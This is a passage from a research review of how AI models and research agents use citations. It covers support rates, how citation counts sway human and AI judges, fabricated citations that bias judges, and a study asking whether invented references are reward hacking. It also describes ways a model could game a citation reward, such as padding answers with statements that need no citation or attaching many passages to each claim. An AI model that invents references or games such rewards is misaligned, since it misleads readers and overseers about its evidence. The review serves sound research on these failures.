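| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.3% | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 100.0% | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
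| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Pixtral Large | 16.7% | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100.0% | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30.0% | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B | 40.0% | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

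More than 94% of links worked for 12 of the 14 models, but the share of citations that supported their claims ranged from 24% to 77%. GPT-5.4's links almost always led to a relevant page, but the page supported the claim less than half the time. A reader who clicks a link and glances at the headline would miss most of these failures.

The support figures are probably too low in absolute terms. When a citation ends a passage, the program applies it to all the preceding sentences that have none of their own. Writers often cite this way, but some of those sentences may be the model's own remarks, which the source can't be expected to support. The judge also checks each page separately, so if a claim combines facts from two pages, both citations can fail.

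Shortened source text might add to the problem. The relevance judge read only the first 5,000 characters of each page. Onweller and colleagues mention no such limit for the support judge, but if there was one, any evidence beyond it would count as missing. The method clearly affects measured accuracy, since Du and colleagues found accuracies of 74% or more for 14 of 16 older systems. All three commercial providers have since released newer models, so the table may not describe what people use now.

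### Whether more citations mean worse ones

Onweller and colleagues conclude that providers whose models give more citations have lower rates of factual support. OpenAI's models gave the most citations and had support rates of 39% to 59%, compared with 52% to 77% for Anthropic's. The researchers suggest that a model combining many passages is more likely to mix up which passage each fact came from.

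The comparison is weak evidence for this. The providers differ in their models, training and writing habits, any of which could affect support. The pattern is also inconsistent: Google's models gave fewer citations than OpenAI's, but their average support was slightly lower, at 47% against 50%. Support varied by 25 points among Anthropic's models, more than the gap between any two providers' averages.

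In a second experiment, Onweller and colleagues kept the model the same and tested seven limits on the number of tool calls, meaning requests to search tools. The table shows the share of citations whose page supported the claim.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
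| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The rates for working links and relevance stayed above 92% throughout. The paper gives the average fall in support as about 42%, but this is in percentage points, the mean of 62 for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude. Relative to their starting rates, support fell by 79% for GPT-5.4 and 28% for Claude. More than half of GPT-5.4's fall came between 2 and 10 calls, after which its rate changed little until the last step, while Claude's declined gradually.

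This is better evidence than the comparison of providers, but it concerns search depth, not citation count. Onweller and colleagues do not report how many citations the models gave at each level. More searching could also lead a model to write longer reports with more specific claims, and a claim with a date and a percentage is harder to support than a general one. The samples may also have been small. Claude's results at ten calls would fit 39 citations, with 36 working links and 29 supported claims, although larger samples could give the same percentages. GPT-5.4's fall is so large that chance is unlikely to explain it. Claude's is less certain, but it is nearly unbroken, which suggests that it is real.

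Other studies give mixed results on citation count itself. In Rao and colleagues' test on expert questions, GPT-5.1 gave 46 links per question and 8.5% of them failed, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 11 and 4.2% failed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 28 and had the highest failure rate, 9.4%. Seo and colleagues compared models from the same company, which removes some of the differences between providers. Claude Sonnet gave more than twice as many citations per answer as Claude Haiku, with almost the same rate of distortion (13.1% and 12.3%). Perplexity's reasoning model gave half as many citations as its standard model and distorted 18.0% of them, compared with 34.1% for the standard model, but the reasoning itself may explain the lower rate.

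More citations sometimes came with better support. Of the six systems in DeepTRACE's main comparison, GPT-5's research mode had the most citations per statement (1.4) and the highest accuracy (79.1%) and thoroughness (87.5%). Across all the answers in Seo and colleagues' data, the rate of distortion fell from 33.7% in answers with one to five citations to 28.2% in answers with more than 20. The rate of unsuitable sources rose from 22.4% to 31.7%, perhaps because good sources run out as a model cites more. The number of bad citations can also grow while the rate falls. At these rates, five citations would include about 1.7 distortions and 20 would include 5.6.

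The share of claims that the sources support depends partly on whether it is calculated over cited claims or all claims. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured both for four research agents in *Beyond Single-shot Writing*. The table gives averages per first draft, and the percentages are ratios of those averages.

| Agent | Claims | Cited claims | Supported claims | Supported share of cited claims | Supported share of all claims |
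|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 64.0 | 29.3 | 20.6 | 70% | 32% |
| LangChain Open Deep Research | 62.0 | 35.7 | 27.3 | 76% | 44% |
| DR Tulu | 84.5 | 62.9 | 43.0 | 68% | 51% |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | 153.1 | 125.8 | 96.4 | 77% | 63% |

The agents that cited a larger share of their claims had support for a larger share of everything they wrote, but the claims they cited were not consistently better or worse supported. This is partly because a claim without a citation cannot count as supported in this test, even if it is common knowledge. But the extra citations also help readers who want to check the report. They can verify nearly two-thirds of the claims in Sonar's report and a third of those in OpenAI's, although Sonar's report also has about 29 cited claims that the sources don't support, compared with 9 in OpenAI's.

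Revising a report may remove good citations or make them less reliable. When Chen and colleagues asked Sonar to reflect on its reports and revise them, without giving specific criticism, 68% of the revised versions had no citations. For most of the agents, requests to add content or change the format also lowered the share of cited claims that the sources supported, even though changing the format is no reason to change the evidence.

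## How the number of citations sways readers and AI judges

Studies of whether more citations make human readers favor an answer have had mixed results, and so have studies of AI judges. Even citations that don't support an answer's claims, which were common in Onweller and colleagues' tests, may make readers favor it, since most readers probably don't open the sources.

### Votes in Search Arena

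*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu et al., 2025) collected votes on AI systems that search the web before they answer. The votes came from a section of the Chatbot Arena website, also called Search Arena, which used the same kind of anonymous comparison. From March 18 to May 8, 2025, visitors held 24,069 conversations and cast 12,652 votes. The votes record which answers visitors preferred, and those may not be the correct ones. Three experts judged 100 of the same comparisons and, excluding ties, agreed with the original voters 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

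The researchers added terms for features of the answers to the Bradley-Terry model, as Arena's style control does, to relate those features to the votes. A positive coefficient means that voters tended to prefer the answer with more of a feature. The coefficient for the number of citations was 0.209. If the systems are equally strong and the normalization gives each feature a standard deviation of 1, an answer that is one standard deviation ahead on citations has a $1/(1+e^{-0.209})$, or 55%, chance of winning. The table converts the other coefficients the same way.

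| Feature | Coefficient | Chance of winning when one standard deviation ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Length, all questions | 0.334 | 58% |
| Length, factual lookups | 0.156 | 54% |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 55% |
| Citations that support the claim | 0.285 | 57% |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.273 | 57% |

The number of citations mattered most for requests for analysis and had no significant effect for requests for practical guidance, such as help fixing a program. Answer length mattered less than half as much for factual lookups, such as when Leonardo painted the Mona Lisa, as it did for questions in general.

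The last two rows come from a smaller sample of about 800 conversations. A language model split each answer into claims, compared each claim with the page cited for it, and labeled the page as supporting, irrelevant or contradicting. Voters favored answers with more irrelevant citations almost as much as answers with more supporting ones. Contradicting citations had no significant effect. Miroyan and colleagues conclude that the mere presence of citations may influence people.

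That is a reasonable reading, but "irrelevant" probably covers a wide range of pages. The labeling instructions had no option for a page that is on the right topic but doesn't contain the claim. When the researchers looked at these cases, they found some loosely related sources and some claims that went slightly beyond what the source said. A voter might have found such a page useful, or might have had no practical way to notice the problem.

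Miroyan and colleagues also describe their analysis as purely correlational. The answers in each pair differed in many ways, and a system that finds more material may write a better answer as well as cite more sources. Perplexity's Sonar Pro won 63.9% of its comparisons when set to use a large amount of search material and 57.6% at the medium setting. The larger setting also gave longer answers with more citations, so the votes can't be used to tell which of these changes people liked. The Bradley-Terry model adjusts for differences in the systems' general strength, but a single system can still find more material for one question than for another.

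The coefficient for citations also appears to come from a model that doesn't control for length. If so, it partly reflects the voters' preference for longer answers.

Systems that reason before answering generally cited fewer sources than similar systems that don't, yet they tended to do better. The researchers suggest that reasoning helps a system discard irrelevant pages.

With the number of citations held constant, voters slightly favored answers that cited technical sites (0.073), community sites and blogs (0.061) or social media (0.057), and slightly disfavored those that cited Wikipedia (−0.071). Judging from the rejected answers, voters may have disliked Wikipedia citations because its articles can be too broad for a specific question or too old for a question about current events.

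### An experiment with random citations

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested whether citations cause trust by randomly deciding who saw them. They ran the experiment in March 2024 with 303 people recruited online. Each person asked ten questions of their own. GPT-4 answered, the researchers cut any answer longer than three sentences, and the participant rated their trust in it from 1 to 10.

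Participants saw zero, one or five citations. Of the 197 people who saw citations, 110 got relevant ones, which were the top results of a web search for the answer's text. The other 87 got random links from other participants' questions. Each citation appeared as a number, and participants could see its web address only by moving the mouse over it.

People trusted answers with citations significantly more than answers without them, but they trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. Ding and colleagues report that even random citations increased trust, although less than relevant ones did.

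Participants checked the citations of only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%), and checking meant only moving the mouse over a citation number. They gave lower ratings to the answers they checked. Checked answers with random citations averaged 7.55 for trust, not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers with no citations.

Participants chose which answers to check, so the lower ratings do not prove that checking reduced trust. An irrelevant web address could make someone trust an answer less, but a person who already doubted the answer also had more reason to check it. Ding and colleagues favor the second explanation and treat checking as a sign of distrust.

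The gap between random and relevant citations must come from participants who checked the citations or from chance differences between the groups, because anyone who never used the mouse to check would have seen the same thing in either condition. Checks were rare, but 42% of the participants shown citations made at least one, and a single irrelevant link may have made them distrust later answers too.

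The statistical test for the number of citations treats roughly 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave ten of them. The experiment compares three groups of about 100 people, so its results are less certain than the test indicates.

### Researchers who preferred fewer citations

Hou and colleagues found that citation count had the opposite effect on experts. They analyzed 12,249 comparisons from SciArena, in which 102 researchers chose between AI answers to scientific questions, and 169 from ResearchQA, a smaller collection with 31 PhD-level judges. They used a mixed-effects regression, which estimates the overall effect of each feature while allowing for differences between groups, such as subjects or pairs of AI models.

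The table shows how many percentage points an answer's chance of being preferred changes when its lead on a feature grows by one standard deviation. The 95% confidence intervals are in parentheses. Variety is the entropy of an answer's citations, described earlier, and unique content is material the other answer doesn't have.

| Feature | SciArena | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| Number of citations | −3.5 (−5.3 to −1.8) | −6.5 (−12.9 to −0.1) |
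| Variety of sources | +1.8 (0.1 to 3.5) | +11.7 (5.3 to 18.0) |
| Length | −1.2 (−3.4 to 1.0) | +21.4 (13.9 to 29.0) |
| Unique content | +4.2 (1.0 to 7.4) | −0.2 (−8.7 to 8.2) |

The ResearchQA figures are weaker evidence. The sample is small, and every comparison is between the same two models, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The regression does not control for which model wrote each answer, so if one model's answers were both better and longer, part of its advantage could appear as an effect of length.

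Each estimate assumes that the other features stay the same, so the negative effect of citation count applies when an answer cites more often without drawing on a wider range of sources. For example, an answer that cites ten papers once each and an answer that cites the same ten papers three times each both have an entropy of 3.3, but their citation counts are 10 and 30. If the second answer cited thirty papers once each, its entropy would be 4.9, and its greater variety would make up for some of the loss. In SciArena it would probably not make up for all of it, at least for an answer one standard deviation ahead on both features, for which the two effects add up to a loss of about 1.8 points.

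### What could explain the conflict

The studies differ in more than their results:

| | Search Arena | Ding and colleagues | SciArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | Website visitors | People recruited online | Researchers |
| Question topics | Any | Any | Science |
| Origin of the sources | Each system's own search | Links added after the answer | The same documents for both answers |
| Number of citations compared | More against fewer | Zero, one or five | More against fewer, at equal variety |
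| Allowance for length and content | Apparently none for citation count | Random assignment | Statistical adjustment for both |

Ding and colleagues found that having any citations increased trust but having five did not increase it further, which is compatible with the SciArena results. Hou and colleagues included only pairs in which both answers had at least one citation, so they could not measure that initial gain. A first citation may reassure people, while later ones add nothing or become a nuisance.

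Search Arena is harder to reconcile with SciArena, because its answers averaged about six citations and voters still favored those with more. The conflict may come partly from what the researchers counted. Miroyan and colleagues describe their measure as the number of cited sources, which is closer to Hou and colleagues' measure of variety than to their citation count. Both groups of judges liked variety, so the disagreement may be mostly about repeated citations of the same source, which Search Arena did not examine separately.

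The shared documents probably matter too. In Search Arena, a long list of sources could mean that a system had searched more thoroughly. In SciArena, both models wrote from the same retrieved papers, so the one with more citations had no more evidence than the other.

Not adjusting for length could make the Search Arena coefficient too high, since voters there liked longer answers. It is unlikely to explain the negative result in SciArena, where length had no clear effect.

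None of this explains why researchers would dislike additional citations. One possible reason is that SciArena's citations give authors and years in the text, and a single sentence can have four in a row, which makes it tiresome to read. Hou and colleagues also mention the mental effort that citations can add. Researchers may also know the field well enough to recognize from the authors and year that a paper has little to do with the claim. SciArena's judges could open the sources, but the analysis doesn't show how often they did, so it is unclear whether access made a difference.

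These explanations are all untested. Hou and colleagues' results, like those from Search Arena, are correlations. A direct test would give experts and ordinary readers the same answer with different numbers of citations.

### Fake citations and AI judges

Authority bias is the tendency to give a statement more credit because it appears to come from an authority, regardless of the evidence for it. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang et al., 2024) tested six AI judges for this bias on 150 pairs of answers. A language model added an invented citation, such as a plausible book with an author and page number, to one answer in a pair. The researchers measured how often the judge's verdict stayed the same.

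AI judges sometimes change their verdicts even when the answers stay the same, so the researchers also had them repeat unaltered comparisons. The table compares how often verdicts changed with and without alterations to the answers.

| Judge | Same verdict, nothing changed | Same verdict, fake citation added | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 90.6% | 66.2% | 24.4 |
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 78.7% | 13.8 |
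| Qwen2 | 90.4% | 77.9% | 12.5 |
| GLM-4 | 88.4% | 79.6% | 8.8 |
| Claude 3.5 | 91.5% | 86.5% | 5.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 85.6% | 84.6% | 1.0 |

Fake citations clearly affected ChatGPT, GPT-4o and Qwen2. With only 150 pairs, the differences for Claude 3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo could be due to chance. Invented web addresses changed fewer verdicts than invented books or quotations.

These rates count changed verdicts without showing which answer benefited. In Ye and colleagues' main example, the fake citation goes to the weaker answer, so a changed verdict would favor that answer. In a case study, a judge also gave the citations as a reason for its preference. But the table alone does not rule out that some judges turned against an answer because of its citation.

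Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, tried to exploit authority bias by adding references to a model's answers, but its score fell. They had GPT-4o mini judge a small Llama model's answers to the questions in Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark that scores a model by comparing its answers with a baseline model's. In one version, they added genuine references on the general subject, such as web development, to the end of each answer. In the other, they spread five to seven more closely matched references through the text. The model lost 49% of its original score in the first version and 48% in the second. The judge often called the references unnecessary and gave them as a reason for the lower score.

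In a separate test in the same paper, the researchers changed one important fact in each answer from another model, and that model's score fell by only 13%. The two tests used answers from different models, so the percentages are not strictly comparable, but GPT-4o mini seems to have lowered scores more for superfluous references than for a factual error.

These results do not necessarily contradict each other. Ye and colleagues invented a source to fit the answer, while Feuer and colleagues added several references, some of them only loosely related. A judge could well be impressed by one plausible citation but put off by seven. Many Arena-Hard-Auto questions are also about programming and other technical tasks, where a list of references can look out of place. Feuer and colleagues say that a more precise attempt might still work.

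### Four judges and the same scientific answers

Hou and colleagues gave the SciArena comparisons to four AI judges, which had no access to the cited papers. Skywork-Critic was trained specifically to judge answers, and the other three are general-purpose models. The effects are again in percentage points per standard deviation.

| Judge | Number of citations | Variety of sources | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
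| Researchers | −3.5 | +1.8 | −1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.1 | +7.5 | +10.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +1.4 | +5.2 | +11.1 |
| Qwen3 30B | −0.4 | +6.2 | +9.4 |
| Skywork-Critic 70B | −12.8 | +7.0 | 0.0 |

The AI judges and the researchers all preferred varied sources. The effect of citation count on Gemma's and Qwen's verdicts was small enough to be chance, while Skywork penalized extra citations much more than the researchers did. Training a model on Skywork's verdicts would probably make it cite less, while training on Gemma's might change nothing or slightly increase its citations. The three general-purpose judges also preferred longer answers, but Skywork and the researchers showed no clear preference for them. Telling the judges to ignore length left at least 97% of their verdicts unchanged.

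None of the four judges showed a significant effect of citation count on the smaller ResearchQA collection. They also did not penalize answers whose citations did not match their reference lists. Among the human judges, an answer's chance of being preferred fell 10.1 points when such mismatches increased by one standard deviation.

Hou and colleagues then damaged only the reference list of one answer in each ResearchQA pair. Shuffling the words in the titles or replacing the publication years with false ones lowered the judges' preference for that answer by 5.9 to 20.1 points. False past years lowered it more than future years did, even though a future year is obviously wrong. The past years may have made the sources look old.

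The judges reacted mostly to how the references looked. Swapping the web addresses, so that each title had another paper's link, lowered preference by only 2.0 to 4.0 points, and the effect was significant for only two of the judges. Yet for a reader who wants to check a claim, wrong links are probably worse than wrong years.

### Errors after reading a citation

A citation can also affect whether a model gets a fact right, not just which answer it prefers as a judge. Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026) tested this in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* with AuthorityBench, a set of 220,564 prompts about general knowledge, science, law and medicine. Each prompt contains a true or false claim with a real or fabricated citation. They also presented the claims without citations. Another language model marked whether each response contained false information. The table shows the error rates for seven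 models on a smaller, balanced sample.

| Model | True claim, no citation | True claim, fabricated citation | False claim, no citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.8% | 43.8% | 39.9% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 17.6% | 37.3% | 21.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.1% | 47.1% | 17.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 12.5% | 22.7% | 11.2% |
| Phi-4 Mini | 35.9% | 40.6% | 21.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 20.0% | 24.1% | 42.2% |
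| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.0% | 16.3% | 19.4% |

Every model made more errors about true claims when the claims came with a fabricated citation. Khurana and colleagues say this combination had the highest error rate in every model, but in their figures, Gemma 3 and DeepSeek made more errors on false claims with no citation.

Fabricated citations made Llama, Claude and GPT-5.4 mini worse on true claims but better on false ones, by 6.5 points for Claude and 13.9 for Llama. The paper attributes the errors to the pressure of authority, but these results fit better with a dubious citation making the models more inclined to reject any claim that came with it. The two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini did somewhat worse on false claims with fabricated citations, which is closer to deference.

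A fabricated citation had about the same effect whether it named an obscure journal or a leading one. The wording of the citation mattered more. Putting the citation before the claim, as in "According to...", was one of the two most harmful formats for five of the seven models, while giving only an author and year was the least harmful for six.

Real citations also increased errors on true claims by 2.8 to 15.6 points in six models. However, the "real" citations for general-knowledge claims were genuine publications from fields unrelated to the claims, so there was good reason to distrust them.

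AuthorityBench did not ask the models to grade answers, so its error rates do not measure authority bias in judges. A judge that became similarly suspicious might mark down a correct answer because of a bad citation. That would be a mistake if it were grading only whether the claim is true, but an invented source is still a fault in the answer.

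## Requests for sources and invented citations

An invented citation is a reference to a work that does not exist. Models can invent web addresses even with a search tool, but the problem is easier to study in models that must cite from memory. A model may invent a citation because it has not learned a suitable reference and produces a plausible substitute, because training rewards answers for looking well sourced, or both.

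### Missing knowledge and rewarded guesses

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue for both. Their argument about knowledge concerns pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. They prove that producing valid statements is harder than recognizing them, in the sense that a pretrained model's rate of false statements is at least about twice its error rate at telling valid statements from false ones.

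Facts that follow no pattern are especially difficult for language models. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. References are similar because a paper's subject does not determine its authors or year, and few texts mention an obscure paper.

When a model doesn't know of a suitable paper, it may name one anyway instead of admitting this. Kalai and colleagues attribute this behavior to grading. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". A guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0, so guessing is the better choice whenever $p > 0$.

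They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in each question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A guess then earns on average

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$. For a threshold of 80%, the penalty is 4 points. This matches the break-even penalty in the five-point model, where 80% of further claims were true.

Counting citations without checking them creates a stronger incentive to make things up than right-or-wrong grading does, because an invented reference always gets full credit. Human raters may add to the problem, since reward models inherit their preference for confident, fluent answers, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025). Tone is also a poor guide to which answers are guesses. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of models' wrong answers expressed no doubt.

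### An experiment on post-training

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tried to separate the two explanations. The study was preregistered, meaning that Naboulsi published the hypotheses and planned analysis before testing any model. It used 900 questions, divided equally among US federal case law, academic literature and medicine. Each subject had 100 questions of each type:

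- Known questions ask for well-indexed works that a competent model should be able to cite.
- Obscure questions ask for real works with only 2 to 49 citations, which a model is unlikely to have memorized.
- Unanswerable questions ask for works that do not exist, so any reference offered as the answer is an invention.

If models invented citations only because they lacked knowledge, they should behave similarly on obscure and unanswerable questions, since they can't recall the right work in either case. Naboulsi predicted that if rewards were responsible, later training would increase invented citations most on obscure questions, where the incentive to invent them was supposed to be strongest.

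The main analysis covered three families of open models: Tülu 3 with 8 billion parameters, Tülu 3 with 70 billion, and OLMo 2 with 13 billion. Each family had four versions. One was the base model, which had only been pretrained, and the others came from three successive stages of post-training: imitation of example answers, preference training and a final round of training. A larger analysis added three more models, for a total of 15.

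Every model answered every question four times, each time with a different prompt. The first prompt contained only the question, and the second also asked for at least two academic citations. The third told the model to admit uncertainty instead of guessing. The fourth asked for at least three substantial paragraphs without mentioning sources, to separate the effect of requesting citations from that of requesting a longer answer.

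A program looked up the citations in databases, and an AI judge with web search checked those the program could not confirm. An answer counted as containing invented citations if it had at least one. Answers without citations counted as having none invented.

Under the original plan, every database match counted as real, but 8 of the 20 matches that Naboulsi checked by hand were invented. The study therefore reports a registered analysis, which follows the plan, and a corrected one, in which the judge also examined 6,852 of the matches. The figures below are from the corrected analysis unless stated otherwise.

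#### Effects of training and prompts

Models invented citations far more often after post-training. On obscure questions, the estimated share of answers with an invented citation rose from 4.8% for base models to 56.7% at the final stage. With all 15 models included, it rose from 8.1% to 44.8%. Base models seldom cited anything, so their low rates are not evidence that they were careful. Only 5.3% of the OLMo base model's answers contained a citation, compared with 76.3% for the final version.

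Most of the increase occurred in the first stage of post-training. The odds of an invented citation were 10 times those of the base models after training on example answers and 17 times after preference training, with no further rise at the final stage. This weakens the case that preference training is the main cause. Models may first learn what a well-sourced answer looks like by copying examples, although the people who chose those examples may have favored answers with references.

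Asking for citations had a large effect on post-trained models, as these estimated percentages of answers with an invented citation show:

| Models | Question only | Citations requested | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 base models | 9.0 | 0.8 | −8.3 |
| 9 post-trained models | 34.2 | 73.7 | +39.5 |
| 4 base models (larger set) | 11.9 | 10.1 | −1.8 |
| 11 post-trained models (larger set) | 35.2 | 74.9 | +39.8 |

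Asking for sources therefore raised the rate of invention in post-trained models by 47.8 points relative to base models, or by 41.5 points in the larger set. The rise in post-trained models alone is a firmer result than this comparison, because the base models responded inconsistently. The original base models almost stopped citing when asked for sources, which accounts for part of the 47.8 points. In Qwen2.5-72B, the base model added later, the rate of invention instead rose from 47.8% to 71.7%, for reasons Naboulsi could not identify.

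The same model invents references about twice as often when someone asks for them. Missing knowledge can explain why a model gets a reference wrong, but not this increase, because a request for citations does not change what the model knows.

Longer answers explain only part of the rise in invented citations. Post-trained models invented citations in 45.5% of answers when asked for several paragraphs and in 73.8% when asked for citations, a difference of 28.4 points. The difference was 12.6 points in the registered analysis, which missed more invented citations in the answers with the most citations.

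Some of the remaining effect comes from citation count, since an answer with more citations has more chances to include an invented one. In the larger set, asking for sources multiplied the odds of an invented citation by a factor 6.75 times as large in post-trained models as in base models. Adjusting for the number of citations reduced this ratio to 2.28. The adjustment can't fully separate the effect of the request from the effect of citation count, because the request itself leads models to cite more.

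#### The missing concentration

Invention rose across all three types of question. Contrary to the prediction, the rise was not significantly steeper on obscure questions than on known ones, and in the larger set of models it was, if anything, slightly less steep. With the original 12 models, the study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. The larger set raised this to 83%, so its negative result is more informative.

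The result is evidence against the idea that models strategically target certain questions for invented citations, but it is weaker evidence against the idea that rewards encourage invention. A reward for the number of references would encourage a model to invent them whenever it runs out of real ones. A model may also be unable to tell an obscure work from a nonexistent one, and would then probably treat the two types of question alike.

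#### An evaluator that counts

Naboulsi also simulated a careless evaluator that scored answers by the number of citations, their format, and how plausible the authors and venues looked, but never checked whether the cited works existed. The evaluator learned from Tülu answers and then compared 3,600 pairs of OLMo answers, each with one from the base model and one from the final version. It preferred the final version 86% of the time.

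The evaluator had this preference almost entirely because the favored answers contained more citations, not because the invented references had convincing details. Among 904 pairs with equal numbers of citations, the preference fell to 51.6%, with 856 ties.

The simulation shows that such an evaluator would reward models that invent more citations, but it is not evidence that any developer has trained a model with one. Real judges are less consistent than the simulated evaluator. The researchers who acted as judges in Hou and colleagues' study tended to prefer fewer citations when variety was equal. But the base model averaged 0.09 citations per answer and the final version 1.31, so many comparisons were between an answer with no citations and an answer with at least one, the difference that increased trust in Ding and colleagues' experiment.

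#### Reliability and the rival explanation

The absolute rates are uncertain because the judge made many mistakes. In a check of 150 citations, it caught 78% of the invented ones, and 78% of the citations it labeled as invented were in fact invented. Naboulsi alone labeled the citations for these checks. Partway through the study, the judge also became more likely to label citations as invented, though tests found no sign that this affected some training stages more than others. The models had between 8 and 72 billion parameters and no search tools, so the rates may not apply to the leading commercial systems.

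Instruction-following could also explain the results. Post-training teaches models to do what users ask, so a model asked for two citations it can't look up may invent them even if training never rewarded citations. The request for long answers rules out length as the full explanation, but it doesn't rule out instruction-following. Naboulsi's answer to the question in the paper's title is "possibly, but not proven", which is fair. Settling the question would require training copies of the same model with different rewards for citations.

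### Rewards that check support

Developers can avoid rewarding invented citations by checking each one before giving credit. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, did this while training an 8-billion-parameter research model. The model searches for material and attaches the identifier of a retrieved passage to each claim it cites. A program can then detect an invented identifier by looking it up. The main reward comes from rubrics, and a smaller citation reward is added to it:

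$$r_{\text{cit}} = 0.6\,\overline{F_1} + 0.4\,R_{\text{fmt}}$$

$R_{\text{fmt}}$ is the share of the cited identifiers that match a retrieved passage, or 0 if the answer cites nothing. $\overline{F_1}$ is the average score of the answer's claims. An AI judge gives each claim two marks:

- Support, $r$, is 1 if the cited passages fully support the claim, 0.5 if they partly support it and 0 if they don't. A claim without a citation gets 1 if it needs none and 0 if it needs one.
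- Relevance, $p$, is 1 if the cited passages are relevant to the claim and 0 if they aren't. A claim without a citation always gets 1.

The score for a claim is $2rp/(r+p)$, or 0 if both marks are 0. An invented example with five claims shows how this works:

| Claim | $r$ | $p$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited, full support | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cited, partial support | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cited, relevant passage but no support | 0 | 1 | 0 |
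| Uncited, needs a citation | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Uncited, needs no citation | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The average is 0.53. If all three identifiers are real, the citation reward is 0.6 × 0.53 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.72. If the model made up the identifier for the third claim, the reward falls to 0.59.

Simply adding citations does not raise this reward, but a model could still game it. It would get the full 0.4 for using real identifiers, even if none of the passages supported anything. It could also pad the answer with statements that need no citation, since each of these gets a perfect score. Adding five such statements to the example raises the reward from 0.72 to 0.86.

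A model could also attach many passages to every claim. The judge reads all the passages cited for a claim together, so one good passage can hide several useless ones. The formula also doesn't measure whether a source is trustworthy. A model can also score well on support by copying passages word for word. Shao and colleagues mention this tactic and use rubrics that change during training to penalize such behavior.

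Two other small rewards still involve counting. The model earns one for including at least one citation, and the other rises with the number of searches, up to three. Both are capped, so the model cannot keep earning more by adding citations or searches.

Reinforcement learning with all these rewards raised citation precision by 25.2 points and recall by 20.0 on a benchmark of scientific questions. The citation reward may not account for much of the gain, since Shao and colleagues got comparable overall performance when they continued a training run with and without it. In the main run, they turned it off after 650 steps because it was slow and no longer seemed to help. They turned it back on at step 3,350 because citation performance had dropped, which suggests it was useful over a longer period.

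DR Tulu was trained to cite sources that support its claims, but its cited claims were the least often supported in Chen and colleagues' comparison of four research agents. It is a small model, which may partly explain the result.

### Training models where to cite

Rewarding well-supported citations also requires knowing which claims need them. Ando and Harada (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, took sentences that Wikipedia editors had marked as problematic, showed them in pairs to 402 people, and asked which one in each pair should have a citation. After they removed broken sentences, 2,596 pairs remained. People most often chose medical statements, picking them over vaguely worded sentences in 75.9% of comparisons between the two.

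Eleven language models were given the same choices and agreed with people 50% to 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Most too often chose sentences that Wikipedia editors had tagged "citation needed", perhaps because the tag is common in their training data. They chose sentences containing numbers or people's names less often than people did. Mistral Small, for example, chose sentences with numbers 48.0% of the time, compared with 61.9% for people.

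Ando and Harada then used about half of the pairs to train five of the models on the human choices. Agreement on the remaining pairs rose by an average of 5.76% relative to its starting level. The smallest model, Llama 1B, gained the most, 11.8%, enough to raise 50% agreement to about 56%. Llama 70B and Mistral Small got slightly worse.

These gains are modest, and it is unclear how much higher agreement could go. Only one person judged each pair, so the data do not show how often people agree with one another. A choice between two sentences also doesn't show whether both need a citation or neither does, so a model can't learn from these choices how many citations an answer should have.

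The training did not check sources, so a model could learn to put an invented reference where a reader wants one. DR Tulu's reward does check sources, but it relies on an AI judge to decide which uncited claims need citations, and Ando and Harada's results suggest that models' judgments on this often differ from people's.

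## Concept density: counting ideas, claims and terms

Researchers have no agreed measure of concept density. A concept can be an idea, an informative word, a name, a claim or a technical term, so two people may get very different numbers for the same answer.

### Five measures and one passage

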